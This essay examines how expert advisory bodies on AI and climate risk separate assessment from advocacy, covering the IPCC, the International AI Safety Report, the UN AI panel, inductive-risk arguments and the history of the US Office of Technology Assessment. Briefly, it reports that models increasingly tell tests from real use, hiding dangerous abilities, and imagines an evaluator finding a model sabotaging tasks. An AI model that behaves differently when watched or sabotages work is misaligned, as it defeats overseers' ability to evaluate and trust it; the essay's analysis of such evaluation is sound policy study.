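# Assessment and advocacy in expert advice on AI risk

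## What counts as assessment and what counts as advocacy

Governments that face a technical risk often ask a group of experts to report on it. An assessment is the group's organised judgement, written for decision-makers, of what the experts know, how sure they are and where they disagree. Advocacy is an attempt to move the decision towards a particular outcome, openly or through the choice and presentation of evidence. The main international bodies on climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) promise assessment, disown advocacy and decline to make recommendations. The usual reasoning is that a body keeps its credibility by staying out of policy, and that governments listen to credible bodies.

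A finding states a fact or likelihood and names no action. For example, developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so these abilities could go undetected. A policy option sets out a possible action and its likely consequences without preferring it to the others. Governments could require developers to keep testing after release, which would catch some behaviour that earlier tests miss but would cost money and need access to private systems. They could also fund research into tests that models fail to recognise, which would take longer and might not work. A recommendation is a statement that a named actor should take a named action, such as "Parliament should require developers to retest their models every three months".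 Only the finding comes from the report; the options and the recommendation are illustrations. A reader needs evidence about models to accept the finding, but accepting the recommendation also requires a view on how much cost and intrusion a given reduction in risk is worth.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, uses nearly the same distinctions. Under GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), policy options "do not endorse a particular course of action" and are meant for policymakers broadly, whereas GAO's ordinary audits often include recommendations. GAO analysts can offer options only after defining a policy objective, so even a neutral list of options depends on someone's choice of objective. GAO also concedes that its lists may be incomplete.

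Some statements do not fit neatly into one category. "Risks must be effectively managed", a phrase from the summary of the 2026 AI report, reads as a recommendation but does not name anyone who should act. Advice is harder to classify when the reader has already chosen a goal and one option is plainly the best way to reach it. *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review at the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, calls such advice an "empirically based policy prescription", meaning a directive that the data in a report support and that depends little on the decision-maker's values. The review gives a study of the transport of hazardous materials as an example. It also found that OTA staff differed widely over which directives were empirical and which were preferences.

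### Advocacy without a recommendation

A ban on recommendations does not remove advocacy. In the same internal review, five staff members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) read 18 of its reports and found lapses of objectivity in seven. They traced a few of the lapses to recommendations and the rest to other causes. In one report, the arguments were so one-sided or thinly supported that it seemed open to the charge of "outright advocacy", though the reviewers would not guess at motive. In another, the analysts assumed a policy was worthwhile and discussed only how to carry it out. Other reports had omissions, perhaps because their authors and outside readers shared blind spots. Only a few of the 18 included options for less federal intervention, a pattern that one outside expert saw as ideological. The reviewers thought it defensible for an agency that wrote mainly for Congress,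 but warned that a missing option can look like bias. The count of seven is more likely too low than too high, since OTA's managers had picked the 18 reports as examples of good policy analysis.

Most of these faults are cases of selective framing, which means steering the reader by the choice of questions, evidence, definitions, order or wording while keeping each statement accurate. An assessor could list every known failure of pre-release testing and leave out the dangerous abilities that testing did catch, without recommending anything. The choice of scope can also steer the reader. The 2026 AI report concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that other bodies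 cover the rest. That may well be right, but a minister who reads nothing else will come away with an idea of AI risk that leaves those topics out. Capture is a different problem, in which a body's judgement comes to favour those who fund it, staff it, appoint it or supply its evidence. A captured body can frame selectively instead of recommending anything, but experts may also do this out of conviction, without being captured. Disclosing interests and limiting who may serve help against capture, but they do little about an honest enthusiast, whose selective framing only a reviewer with other views is likely to catch.

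Other people's advocacy can also accompany a text that recommends nothing. When the UN's scientific panel on AI launched its first report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Guterres does not sit on the panel, and his remark does not make its text less neutral. But a government official who hears of the report through the launch will encounter the findings and his appeal together. A similar statement appears inside the 2026 AI Safety Report, where India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data essential in a foreword.

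### Five bodies and their mandates

Most of the evidence on whether restraint is worthwhile comes from five bodies. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served the US Congress until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. The US National Academies are private, non-profit institutions that advise the government and other sponsors. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports to the world's governments on climate science. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the newest of the five.

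| Body | Founded | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 | A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party, chose the director; the director hired staff | The director; the board cleared reports for release | Avoided by custom, with exceptions |
| National Academies | 1863 | The Academies, study by study | The committee of authors, then the Academies' review office | Allowed within the agreed task |
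| IPCC | 1988 | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; elected bureaus of scientists select them | Member governments | Barred by its own principles |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | The UK government chose the chair; over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel | The chair, who has ultimate responsibility | Barred by its founding statement |
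| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of 40 | The panel; its mandate has no approval step for governments | Barred by resolution |

The last column covers restrictions of very different strength. The restriction on the UN panel comes closest to a legal bar. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, member states asked for one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". Panel members have reason to respect the wording because the Assembly may reconsider whether to continue the panel. But the resolution does not define "prescriptive" or stop the panel from setting out options. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's position more strictly, referring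 to a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", a phrase absent from the resolution. The Assembly paid closer attention to preventing capture. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and continue to do so once appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and donors' voluntary contributions must be public.

The IPCC's member governments adopted its restriction themselves. Principles that the IPCC (1998) approved, and later amended, require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", while allowing that authors may need to deal objectively with matters that bear on particular policies. Governments also approve the reports, so the parties with the most at stake in the meaning of "neutral" have a say in how authors apply it. The IPCC (2010) has shortened the principle to "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which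 the UN's AI panel now uses to describe itself. However, the IPCC's initial task in 1988 went beyond neutral assessment to a "comprehensive review and recommendations", according to the terms of reference for the 2010 *Independent Review of the IPCC Assessment Process*.

The bar on policy recommendations in the International AI Safety Report is a term of its commission and has no basis in statute or treaty. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a chair's statement from the Bletchley summit, said that the document "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations". The current edition says that it "does not make specific policy recommendations". The addition of "specific" may not have been deliberate, but it leaves room for general advice, which the 2023 statement seemed to exclude. The current edition also gives the writing team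 "full discretion" over content, so countries can comment through the members they nominated to the advisory panel but cannot veto the text, an arrangement quite unlike the IPCC's.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) avoided recommendations only by custom, and less consistently than its reputation implied. The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* required the agency to "identify alternative programs for achieving requisite goals" and to "present findings of completed analyses". It did not ban recommendations, and it even allowed OTA's governing board to report one if a majority of the board agreed. Later accounts nevertheless treat avoiding recommendations as part of the agency's design. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites Peter Blair, a former OTA manager, for the view that the agency's assessments were to inform debate "without recommending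 specific policy actions". Many OTA staff believed that the law forbade recommendations. In 1993, reviewers of the agency called this "in-house folklore", looked for a written policy from the board or the director, and found none. To their surprise, seven of the 18 reports they read contained explicit or implicit recommendations, and they could see no consistent reason why some reports had them and others did not. In three reports, they judged the recommendations well supported by evidence.

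The National Academies set the limits of expert advice study by study. Before a committee exists, staff and sponsors agree on a "statement of task", which "defines and bounds the scope of the study". The National Academies later instruct reviewers to check that the report covers the whole task without going beyond it, and that evidence supports each conclusion and recommendation. *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) carries a standard notice that reports of its kind "typically include findings, conclusions, and recommendations". A committee's freedom to advise thus depends a good deal on what the sponsor agreed to ask. This keeps experts from taking up policy questions on their own initiative, but it also lets a sponsor exclude an unwelcome question.

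The National Academies distinguish recommendation from advocacy, a distinction the other bodies tend to blur. Their *Principles and practices that guide our work* rules out projects that "would be viewed as advocacy for specific policy or social outcomes", and projects with a "foregone conclusion". The Academies still make recommendations, which they consider legitimate when the evidence supports them and the committee reached them after the inquiry began. They also say they avoid projects that would require value judgements, which is harder to reconcile with making recommendations at all, since a choice between policies nearly always involves one.

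### Two claims to test

The restraint rests on two claims of fact. The first is that silence on policy protects credibility. The Academies hold a mild version, that work which looks like advocacy would "undermine our credibility". OTA's reviewers were warier and thought that any recommendation put the agency's reputation at some risk. Most of the current and former congressional staff they consulted agreed that recommendations were risky for OTA. But many of them added that in a few cases the evidence would favour one option so heavily that OTA might have a duty to report it. Only the strong version, that any recommendation reduces trust, would justify banning the climate and AI bodies from making recommendations. Proof that audiences distrust partisans would support only the mild version.

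The other claim is that credibility brings influence. The National Academy of Sciences' *Study Process* ties the value of the Academies' reports to a reputation for independent and nonpartisan advice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a retrospective that accompanied the agency's archive, identifies its legacy as "the many items of legislation it influenced". Both institutions are describing themselves, and neither passage distinguishes reports that changed a decision from reports that politicians cited to support a decision they had already made. The Office of Technology Assessment also fits the claim poorly, because Congress closed it in 1995, two years after its outside readers ranked it extremely high for reliability and objectivity.

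One of these claims can be false even if the other is true. If audiences trust experts who make recommendations as much as experts who do not, withholding recommendations deprives officials of useful advice and gains nothing. If silence does protect trust but officials need help turning findings into action, an advisory body may be trusted but ignored. OTA's record gives some reason to fear the second outcome. Almost all of its readers in Congress said that options were of little use without an analysis of their effects, and about eight of the 18 reports offered little or no such analysis. Delay may be more harmful with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Experts who report findings without advice leave that choice entirely to officials,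 who may have less time to make it than climate officials had.

OTA and the National Academies offer the closest thing to a natural comparison, because they advised the same government on many of the same subjects for more than two decades. OTA usually withheld recommendations, while the National Academies usually made them. They also differed in much else, including who paid them and who could abolish them, so a difference in how they fared cannot by itself show the effect of making recommendations.

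## Arguments over whether science advice can be neutral

The Office of Technology Assessment and the National Academies put the line between advising and deciding in different places. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can keep to one at all. The case for separating advice from decisions has three premises: facts and preferences differ in kind, elected officials should choose policy goals, and experts who choose those goals lose trust. Someone can accept one premise without the others. For example, a philosopher may doubt that facts are ever free of values and still want parliaments to set the goals.

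### The case for separation

The first premise underlies the distinction between a finding and a recommendation. For example, two ministers may agree on every test result and still disagree about how often developers should retest their AI models. Helgeson, Parker and Tuana, in *How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research*, describe a common picture of how research informs decisions, in which science and ethics have separate tasks. Defenders of this picture accept that scientists have values. Richard Rudner summarised their position in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) before attacking it. In his summary, values may decide which problem a scientist studies, but that choice comes before the research, and bias in the laboratory is a fault to reduce.

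Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, reject such a clean division. Ottmar Edenhofer is an economist who helped lead the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher. They hold that facts and values are always entangled, and point to words that both describe and evaluate, such as "efficiency", "vulnerability" and "risk". "Safe" does the same in a report on AI. But they grant that one can distinguish statements meant to describe from statements meant to prescribe, and the case for separation depends on little more than that distinction.

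The democratic premise is harder to dispute, since voters can remove a minister but not a panel of scientists. Brown and Havstad (2017) argue in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy* that an institution that commands public obedience must answer to the public, and that one with great authority is dangerous if it answers only to itself. This is a good reason to keep experts from making decisions, but a weaker reason to keep them from making recommendations, which a minister can reject. Advice begins to resemble a decision only when the minister has no means of questioning it or would face serious consequences for ignoring it.

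Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect policymakers who do not share an assessment's standpoint to reject all of it, including the parts that are sound. Prospect's *Climatic clarity*, a defence of the IPCC against British critics, argues that the panel can keep attracting the best scientists only by "maintaining and flaunting its neutrality". Experiments have since tested these predictions about how people behave. If trust does depend on looking neutral, a body that cannot avoid value judgements has a motive to hide them.

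### Inductive risk

All of this assumes that experts can at least establish the facts without making value judgements. Rudner disputed that assumption with the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. People rightly demand more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought it high enough.

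A small calculation makes the argument exact. Suppose that an evaluator, who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, puts the probability that a model is dangerous at p. A false alarm costs C_f, perhaps in delay and wasted work, and a missed danger costs C_m. If the evaluator warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f, because the warning does harm only if the model is safe. If the evaluator stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_m. Warning is the cheaper course when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

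p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table gives the threshold for several ratios, and what an evaluator who estimates a 20% chance of danger should do in each case.

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Warn when the probability exceeds | With an estimate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% | Stay silent |
| Equal | 50% | Stay silent |
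| Three times | 25% | Stay silent |
| Nine times | 10% | Warn |
| Ninety-nine times | 1% | Warn |

Two evaluators with the same data and the same estimate can send a government opposite reports without either misreading the evidence, if they weigh false alarms and misses differently. Scientific caution does not remove this judgment, because a panel that announces a danger only when it is 90% sure is acting as if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss, even if no member has ever thought so.

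The formula also assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If acting on it would avert only a third of the loss, a miss that is nine times as bad as a false alarm counts as only three times as bad. The threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the evaluator with an estimate of 20% should stay silent. So the decision to warn can depend on a forecast of what governments and developers will do with the warning, as well as on the model itself.

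Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived Rudner's argument and set limits on it. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recounts how philosophers tried to protect science by allowing values in the discovery of hypotheses but not in their justification, and how Rudner and others then found values in the justification too. Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. On her view, an evaluator who dreads a catastrophe may warn of it at an estimated probability of 10% instead of 50%, but may not raise the estimate from 5% to 20% because of that dread. She also argues that scientists whose results will foreseeably affect the public have a duty to consider the consequences of being wrong, and are negligent if they do not.

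### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher at Princeton, accepted Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave others to decide how to act. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same evidence could justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who simply passes or fails the batch is bound to mislead either the doctor or the vet, while one who reports a probability gives both what they need.

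This reply is especially strong for international assessments, because their readers have different stakes. Given an estimated 20% chance that a model is dangerous, one ministry might pay for further tests and another might leave the model on sale, and both could be right. If the panel had said only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", it would have imposed its own threshold on both.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He seems to be right on the logic, since a person can be 20% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But an advisory body has to publish a number,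 and somebody has to choose how to produce it.

An evaluator might run 200 tests and find that the model clearly sabotages its task in 16 of them and does something in another 24 that may be sabotage or a clumsy mistake. The sabotage rate is 8% if the evaluator counts only the clear cases and 20% if it counts all of them. A reader whose threshold is 10% would reach opposite conclusions from the two rates. The evaluator should publish both, but an assessment contains many such choices, and ten of them with two answers each would yield 1,024 versions of the result, so someone has to choose which versions to show.

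The form of a report raises a similar problem. The IPCC expresses many findings on a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Authors who think the true figure is between 60% and 70% must decide whether to call the finding "likely". In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a repaired version of Rudner's argument, based partly on the form in which scientists must communicate their results to policymakers. She concludes that advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, even if an ideal reasoner with unlimited space would not have to.

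Sometimes an adviser has no defensible probability to report. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians saw no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to some sets of hypotheses. The IPCC often adds a statement of confidence, such as "medium confidence", to a probability. A minister cannot simply put such a statement into the formula above, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, needed a formal decision model to work out how it could guide a choice.

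Rules exist for choosing without probabilities, but each contains an attitude to risk. The best known, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An evaluator who followed it would warn about every model for which a miss would be worse than a false alarm, however remote the danger. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". Frank (2017) recounts in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that Martin Weitzman and others have argued for a similar approach in climate economics, in which the whole analysis is structured around avoiding catastrophe. An adviser who has to represent a possible catastrophe of unknown probability cannot simply quote a figure and leave the judgement about risk to others.

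A moral objection applies even where a figure is available. Frisch (2020) argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* that scientists who hedge their claims to avoid value judgements break a reasonable principle against passing the buck. Officials who lack the training to interpret a hedged statement may need the experts' judgement most. The objection does not apply to a clear probability given with an explanation of what it means for several kinds of decision. Jeffrey's advice is sound when modified in this way. The people who will answer for the action then make the largest value judgement, which is where to set the threshold for action, while experts still make many smaller ones that they cannot delegate.

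An assessment could instead hold every finding to one fixed, demanding standard of evidence, so that nobody can accuse its authors of lowering the bar for claims they like. This predictability is an advantage in a body that serves rival governments. But poor countries have fewer weather stations and climate studies than rich ones, so a high standard excludes more of the harm that they may suffer. Elabbar, a philosopher who takes the IPCC's assessment of climate impacts as a case, argues that it is unjust to apply fixed high standards where the background evidence is so uneven. The same worry arises for AI if most tests are in English.

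### Honest brokers and map-makers

Even if experts cannot avoid value judgements, they can choose how to handle them. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles for experts in his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker expands, or at least clarifies, the range of choices and leaves the decision-maker to narrow it.

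Pielke argues that an expert's proper role depends on the situation. When a tornado approaches, everyone in the building wants to survive, so the forecast is nearly all they need to decide what to do. When people disagree about values and the science is uncertain, more facts will not settle the matter. An expert who acts as if they will is likely to become what he calls a "stealth issue advocate", someone who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. AI policy is clearly the second kind of case.

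Pielke does not count every neutral report as honest brokering. In *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), an article on his website The Honest Broker, named after his book, he strongly supports formal assessments but classes them as a form of science arbitration. By his definitions, a panel that only reports findings is not an honest broker, because it gives the decision-maker no options to choose between. The policy options that the Government Accountability Office writes for Congress come closer to that role. A body barred from making recommendations can still offer options, and if it reads the ban as forbidding those too, it gives up more than the ban requires.

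A list of options can still steer the reader. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They also doubt that politicians can set policy goals before experts look for ways to meet them. In their example, governments decide to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and the cheapest route relies heavily on energy from crops. Growing those crops on a vast scale could raise food prices and lead to land clearing, which would release more greenhouse gas. Governments that learn this may want to add food security to their goals, or even to reconsider the 2°C limit, but experts told only to find the cheapest way to meet a fixed goal might never tell them.

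Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessors to act as map-makers and politicians as navigators. Researchers and affected groups would first set out the problem together, including rival definitions of it. The researchers would then map several routes, each a combination of goals and means, and report the side effects, uncertainties and value judgements in each. The public would then debate the routes and politicians would choose among them, outside the assessment. After governments had acted, researchers would study the results and revise the map. For AI, researchers might compare compulsory testing, legal liability and staged release under several assumptions about the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, as the table above does for a single warning.

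The proposal answers the inductive-risk argument better than silence does, because it brings the disputed assumptions into the open. Its weak point is how the routes are selected. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve politicians and other interested groups, which makes the selection fairer if those groups are representative but otherwise favours the best organised. They admit that the work would be immense. The map can also influence policy. After IPCC reports included scenarios that relied on burning crops for energy and storing the carbon underground, national plans began to include this technology, though it was unproven at that scale. Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen (2021) describe the IPCC as a "corridor-maker" whose map narrows the routes that governments consider.

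*Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo 2026) describes how the IPCC's working group on mitigation tries to stay neutral by making as few choices as possible about which emission scenarios to include. The group accepts scenarios that modelling teams submit if they pass a minimal check, and it sets no limit on how many may come from one model. Relying on submissions does not make the collection neutral, because it reflects which teams had the money and the interest to contribute, and Nappo finds that it covers the range of uncertainty poorly and gives too little detail on effects in particular countries. Nappo leans towards reform, but warns that a more deliberate selection would expose the IPCC to political attack.

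### The climate panel's claim to neutrality

The philosophers Brown and Havstad think that the IPCC's description of itself as "policy-neutral" misleads the public. Governments nominate the panel's authors and approve its reports. According to a source Brown and Havstad cite, governments even negotiated the statement promising neutrality, to limit the panel's influence on climate talks. Yet newspapers present the reports as the findings of independent scientists. Brown and Havstad regard politics in the process as unavoidable and potentially valuable, but they object that the reports draw authority from an independence the panel does not have, and that the public cannot hold influences to account if it does not know about them.

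IPCC procedure reserves line-by-line negotiation by governments for the Summary for Policymakers, but Brown and Havstad write as if it applied to the full reports. They also infer too much from the text's political origin. A document negotiated by rival governments may still favour no policy, since each side can strike out whatever would help the others. Negotiation is more likely to leave the text with little content. Brown and Havstad quote a complaint by one of the 2014 mitigation report's authors that in some places of its summary "not much substance remained".

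Brown and Havstad's criticism is strongest when aimed at the word "neutral", which may mean that no values entered the work, that no government influenced it, or that it does not favour one policy over another. The IPCC could achieve only the last of these, but readers can easily take the word in either of the other senses. Brown and Havstad would drop the ideal of value-free science and have climate scientists state their value judgements in publications, much as they now declare conflicts of interest. They note that researchers once resisted those declarations too, but soon made them routinely. The comparison is imperfect because opponents can check a declared shareholding as a matter of fact, while a declared value judgement gives those with other values a reason to stop reading.

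### Boundary work

Sociologists ask how people come to treat one statement as science and another as politics. Thomas Gieryn called the drawing of this line boundary work. *Science for transformative change* (2024), an interview study of 18 IPCC experts, summarizes his argument that no absolute test separates science from everything else, so experts win authority by marking out a territory, excluding rivals from it and persuading audiences to respect the border. Gieryn sees boundary work as strategic and motivated by interests. A scientist who dismisses a rival's results as tainted by industry money is doing boundary work, and so is a minister who dismisses an awkward finding as political. The interviews support part of this account, since all 18 experts drew a clear boundary between science and policy but none explicitly defined either.

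In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff described similar behaviour among the scientific advisers of US regulatory agencies. Many of their questions, such as how far to trust an animal study as a guide to human cancer, mixed evidence with policy so thoroughly that nobody could separate the two in advance. Advisers and officials decided case by case what to call science, and calling a question scientific made it harder for opponents to reopen. In her view, the arrangements that worked best politically left advisers and agencies some room to negotiate the boundary between science and policy. Her later work adds that countries differ in how they test public claims to knowledge, which may help to explain why American and German reviewers disagreed sharply over the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram of climate risks.

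The line between assessment and advocacy can be useful even if people negotiated where to draw it. People also negotiated the voting age, and biology does not determine that it should be eighteen, but the rule is useful because everybody knows it and officials apply it to everyone alike. A negotiated boundary between findings and recommendations can be useful for the same reasons, because readers then know which statements the experts vouch for and which choices a minister must defend. It works badly when experts move it to suit the conclusion, or when nobody has agreed on it. The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment, for example, had no agreed rule on recommendations.

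Philosophers can show that advisers make value judgements and that some ways of handling them are more candid than others, but finding out how readers will respond takes evidence. If audiences accept an openly stated threshold but object when they discover a hidden one, disclosure is prudent as well as honest. If they object to both, a body that serves hostile governments may have to choose between being candid and being listened to. It also takes evidence to establish whether officials make better use of a probability and a set of options than of a plain recommendation. Nappo makes the same point about the IPCC's scenarios, where the choice between neutrality and relevance is "not merely one of philosophical principles, but of facts".

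## Institutional history: the US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, beginning what became a long trial of restrained advice. Members of Congress had complained for a decade that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. OTA was to give legislators their own source of advice, which both parties had to be able to use.

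### From request to report

OTA's board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, so neither party could win a disputed vote alone. The chair alternated between the two chambers. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress could not request a full assessment individually.

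The consultant Michael Warner, a critic of OTA, gives the fullest account of its working procedure in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Each assessment went through 15 stages, starting with talks between OTA staff and committee staff. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers, usually met three times to criticise the work. As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director received a memo listing the main criticisms and OTA's replies, and the board saw the memo before approving release. A typical report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000. Warner thought these controls were as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies, though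 he wanted the panels to have a veto.

OTA's reports usually ended with options and their likely consequences, but staff also helped committees after publication. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, former OTA manager Peter Blair recalls that during the late-1980s debate over the Clean Air Act, both sides of the committees asked OTA staff to model how a provision would affect a particular state. In another study, OTA examined whether the electricity system would collapse if Congress deregulated it, and found that it would not if Congress proceeded carefully. Although this finding was not a recommendation, it greatly helped a committee chairman whom the utilities were warning of a collapse.

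Blair says that only OTA's first assessment made recommendations. In his view, the agency soon realized that making them had probably been a mistake, since a recommendation would require information beyond the assessment, and OTA wanted to stay out of disputes over values. OTA's internal reviewers found recommendations in several later reports, so his account cannot be literally true, and he is probably describing what the managers intended. He also grants that some readers might infer a recommendation from how a report presented its options.

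### Bimber's theory of many masters

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes this restraint to the structure of the legislature. Expert agencies, Bimber argues, depend on politicians for money and protection. An agency with a single master, such as an office that serves the president, gains by helping him win, and its experts feel pressure to take his side because the agency has no other protector if its findings embarrass him. But power in Congress is divided between two parties, two chambers and many committees, and the minority of one year may control the budget a few years later. An agency that helps one faction there makes enemies who can later cut its funds. In his view, its safest course is to be useful to all factions and not take sides, whatever its experts privately believe.

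Bimber tested the theory by tracing OTA's dealings with Congress and comparing the agency with three other congressional agencies: the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Because all four served Congress, the comparison holds many things constant but provides little direct evidence about agencies with a single master. Some of that evidence comes from OTA's early years. In 1977, Representative Marjorie Holt resigned from its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the agency. OTA won wider acceptance only after reforms and staff changes in the late 1970s. This fits the theory, although Warner also reports that critics on the left were then calling OTA a rubber stamp for the White House.

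### Missile defence

In March 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme with the ultimate goal of "eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". It became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA hired Ashton Carter, a former employee who later became Secretary of Defense, to write a background paper on whether lasers, particle beams and similar weapons could stop Soviet missiles soon after launch. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) distinguished a near-perfect defence of American cities from partial defences, which might protect some missile silos or disrupt a small attack.

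Carter used a simple calculation to argue against near-perfect defence. Suppose an attacker has ten warheads and the defender has ten silos, only one of which must survive. The attacker aims one warhead at each silo, and the defender waits until the last moment to choose which silo to save, so one perfect interceptor is enough. Now suppose the defender must save every one of ten cities, and each interceptor can protect only the city where it is based. The attacker can aim all ten warheads at any one city, so every city needs ten interceptors, 100 in all. If the attacker doubles its arsenal, the defender needs one more interceptor for the silos but 100 more for the cities. Carter added that experts had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed weapon, that the Soviet Union could redirect its missiles towards cities, and that missile defence would not stop bombers or cruise missiles.

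Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was a very remote prospect, one that "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". The remoteness is a finding, but the quoted words come close to a recommendation, though without specifying who should act. Carter could have left them out, as he did earlier in the paper when he called the prospect "extremely remote" without mentioning policy. He was more restrained about partial defences, setting out the arguments on both sides and the analysis policymakers would need before choosing.

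The goal Carter chose to assess mattered as well as his wording. He gave most prominence to the aim Reagan had announced, but he also noted that the programme's goal remained unclear and quoted Reagan's science adviser as saying that a defence "would not have to be perfect" to deter an attack. A supporter of partial defence could accept all of Carter's engineering analysis and still object that his headline conclusion was about the wrong programme.

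The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging numerous errors. OTA's director, John Gibbons, consulted three outside experts, who all advised him to keep it in print. Their support is weaker evidence than it appears, because one of them, the physicist Charles Townes, publicly opposed the programme, and Carter had thanked another, the retired general Glenn Kent, for help with the paper. The critics also had interests of their own. They included the missile programme's study team and Heritage, which had already published a case for space weapons. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate whether Carter and an OTA manager had disclosed classified material.

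Warner's better argument was about procedure. Background papers did not need the board's approval, and Carter's paper cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit on what the director could spend on his own authority. OTA sent the paper to board members on a Monday, Senator Larry Pressler released it on Tuesday, and Gibbons read long passages from it to a Senate committee on Wednesday. Many readers then mistook one consultant's judgement for the agency's. By issuing the paper this way, OTA gave up some of its best protection against a charge of bias on the subject where it most needed that protection.

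Following the full procedure might not have spared OTA the charge of partisanship. In March 1984, before OTA had sent the board Carter's paper, Senator Ted Stevens warned that by taking up such partisan issues Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency. The board nevertheless ordered a full assessment of missile defence that month. OTA gave the study an advisory panel that included Carter. Warner counted about four critics of the programme on the panel for every sympathiser. The assessment appeared in 1985, and OTA's *SDI* (1988) followed with more technical detail. Republicans in Congress and the Reagan administration received all three publications badly. Blair maintains that the work was a technical inquiry into whether the system would function, and that the evidence at the time indicated it would not. A president's supporters are likely to see that conclusion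 as partisan however an agency words it.

### The polygraph

Five months before Carter's paper, OTA had published another report that was awkward for the administration, on polygraph (lie detector) testing. A polygraph records changes in breathing, circulation and sweating while an examiner asks questions and judges whether the answers are truthful. In 1983, the administration authorised federal agencies to require the test when investigating leaks, and later to use it for routine screening of employees with access to highly classified information. The chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations and its senior minority member asked OTA to assess the scientific evidence on the test.

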